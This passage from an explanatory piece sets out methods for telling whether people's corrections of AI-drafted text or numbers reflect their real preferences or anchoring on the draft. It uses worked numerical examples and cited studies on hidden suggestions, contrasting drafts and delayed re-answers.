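Most developers will need something simpler. The table shows the results several tests would give if a person had corrected 90 to 74, depending on why they stopped there. For simplicity, it assumes that a changed preference moved all the way from 50 to 74 and stayed there.

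| Test | Proposal was nearly right | Effort of editing | Pulled judgement | Changed preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person answers before seeing the proposal | 74 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Similar people answer while the suggestion stays hidden | 74 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Similar people correct a proposal at 10 | 74 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| The person answers again later, without a proposal | 74 | 50 | 50 | 74 |
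| The person chooses between finished versions at 74 and 50 | 74 | 50 | 74 | 74 |

No single test separates all four explanations, but combining an independent answer, a later answer and a choice between finished versions would, at least in this idealised case.

One test is to have people give their own answer before they see the system's proposal. If someone first answers 74, effort and anchoring aren't needed to explain their correction. If they first answer 50, they wouldn't have produced the proposal themselves, but the test doesn't show why they kept so much of it. The drawback is that people must do the whole task before getting any help. Their first answer may also influence the correction, although people in the study of political paragraphs edited the AI's version very little even after writing their own.

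*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to limit the work of labelling data for the language-learning company Duolingo. Annotators decided what short sentences in 11 languages revealed about the speaker, such as whether the speaker was an adult. They did this before anyone considered the AI's labels, partly to avoid anchoring. A senior expert then checked a random sample of the labels and some of those where the annotator and the AI disagreed, keeping the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. This uses the expert's time well but rarely catches mistakes that the annotator and the AI both make.

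Gao, Monroe and colleagues did not compare this process with one in which annotators saw the AI's labels first, so it isn't clear how much anchoring the process prevented. The AI had also helped to write the annotators' guidelines, and an answer given independently of the AI's suggestion can still depend heavily on the instructions. The guidelines made a large difference in some languages. For the speaker's gender, the new labels agreed almost perfectly with the old ones in Japanese and Italian, but hardly at all in English and Chinese.

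The system can also record its proposal without showing it on a small, random share of tasks. If people average 50 without seeing the proposal of 90 and 74 after seeing it, the average has moved 24 of the 40 points toward the proposal. This gives a γ of 0.6 without a second proposal. Schroeder and colleagues' comparison of annotators with and without suggestions shows how large the difference can be.

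Hiding 5% of the drafts for 10,000 emails would give 500 independent answers. If individual answers typically vary by 20 points, this would measure the average to within about 2 points. It would reveal little about any one user, who might write only two or three of those emails. Hiding suggestions would also be hard to justify where they might prevent a serious mistake, as in medicine.

One test is to show similar people contrasting drafts. If they correct a draft of 90 to 74 but a draft of 10 to 26, the two corrections can't both be what they wanted before they saw a draft. But the effort of correcting, a judgement pulled toward the draft, or a changed preference could each produce this result. Most of the evidence that starting points matter comes from experiments of this kind, including those with prices, jokes and scientific abstracts.

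The main drawback is that some people receive a worse draft. A developer could instead use drafts at 85 and 95, which people would correct to 71 and 77 if γ is 0.6. But with drafts 10 points apart instead of 80, the developer would need 64 times as many corrections to measure γ as precisely. Very extreme drafts can also fail, because people may ignore them. Burone and Leitner chose starting figures near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the answers in a pilot survey, as a compromise between precision and credibility.

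The most direct way to see whether a preference has changed is to ask the person again after a week, without the draft. An answer of 50 would suggest that the draft had no lasting effect. If they gave their earlier answer of 74 again, the effort of editing would be an unlikely explanation, since there was no draft to edit. But they might have remembered that answer, so it would help to use a similar but different task. People who never saw a draft should answer again too, because tastes can change for other reasons.

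This test has the least evidence behind it. The studies of ratings and co-writing described earlier did not follow people for long enough to show whether the effects last. The test is also awkward to run outside an experiment, since users have no reason to rewrite an email they sent last week and some will not come back.

None of the first four tests can distinguish people who stay close to the starting answer because editing takes effort from people whose judgement has been pulled towards it, so the developer would also need something like the one-click choice between finished versions described earlier.

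### What is the opposite of an email?

It is easy to put one score above a person's preference and another below it, but much harder to do this with text, because a draft can differ from what someone wants in tone, length, content and order all at once. Asking a language model for "the opposite" of a formal email might produce one that is casual, short and missing an important fact. If people then edited the two drafts differently, the developer couldn't tell which of these differences was the cause.

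Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues designed a test that suggests how to vary one preference at a time. They split each simulated user's preferences into separate parts, such as using emojis, and had a language model score a text on each part from −2 (clearly contradicts it) to +2 (clearly shows it). Edit distance can't replace these scores, because two texts in exactly the same style can share few words. The researchers also tried to avoid parts that overlap, such as "use archaic language" and "write in the style of old-timey radio". A developer could create two drafts that score −2 and +2 on one part and about the same on all the others. This resembles Harrison and colleagues' method of moving one slider at a time, although a language model can't hold everything else fixed as exactly as a colour slider can.

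Some parts may be impossible to vary this way. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that an instruction from an earlier test, to use "skillful foreshadowing", was too vague to have much effect on the text. The two drafts should also be equally good. Translators change poor translations more than good ones, so if one draft is worse, people will probably keep less of it, and its pull will be weaker.

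Two drafts can pull with different strength even when they differ by only one sentence. In the earlier example, 30% of people deleted a closing apology from the draft and only 5% added one when it was missing. Suppose half of them would include an apology if they wrote the email themselves. An apology then appears in 70% of the emails that started with one and in 5% of the others. With 100% and 0% as the two proposals, the formula gives a γ of 0.65 and implies that only 14% of people want an apology. The real weights are 0.4 for the draft with the apology and 0.9 for the draft without it, but the developer couldn't tell this from the two drafts alone. The developer could find the right figure, 50%, by having a third group write the email without a draft.
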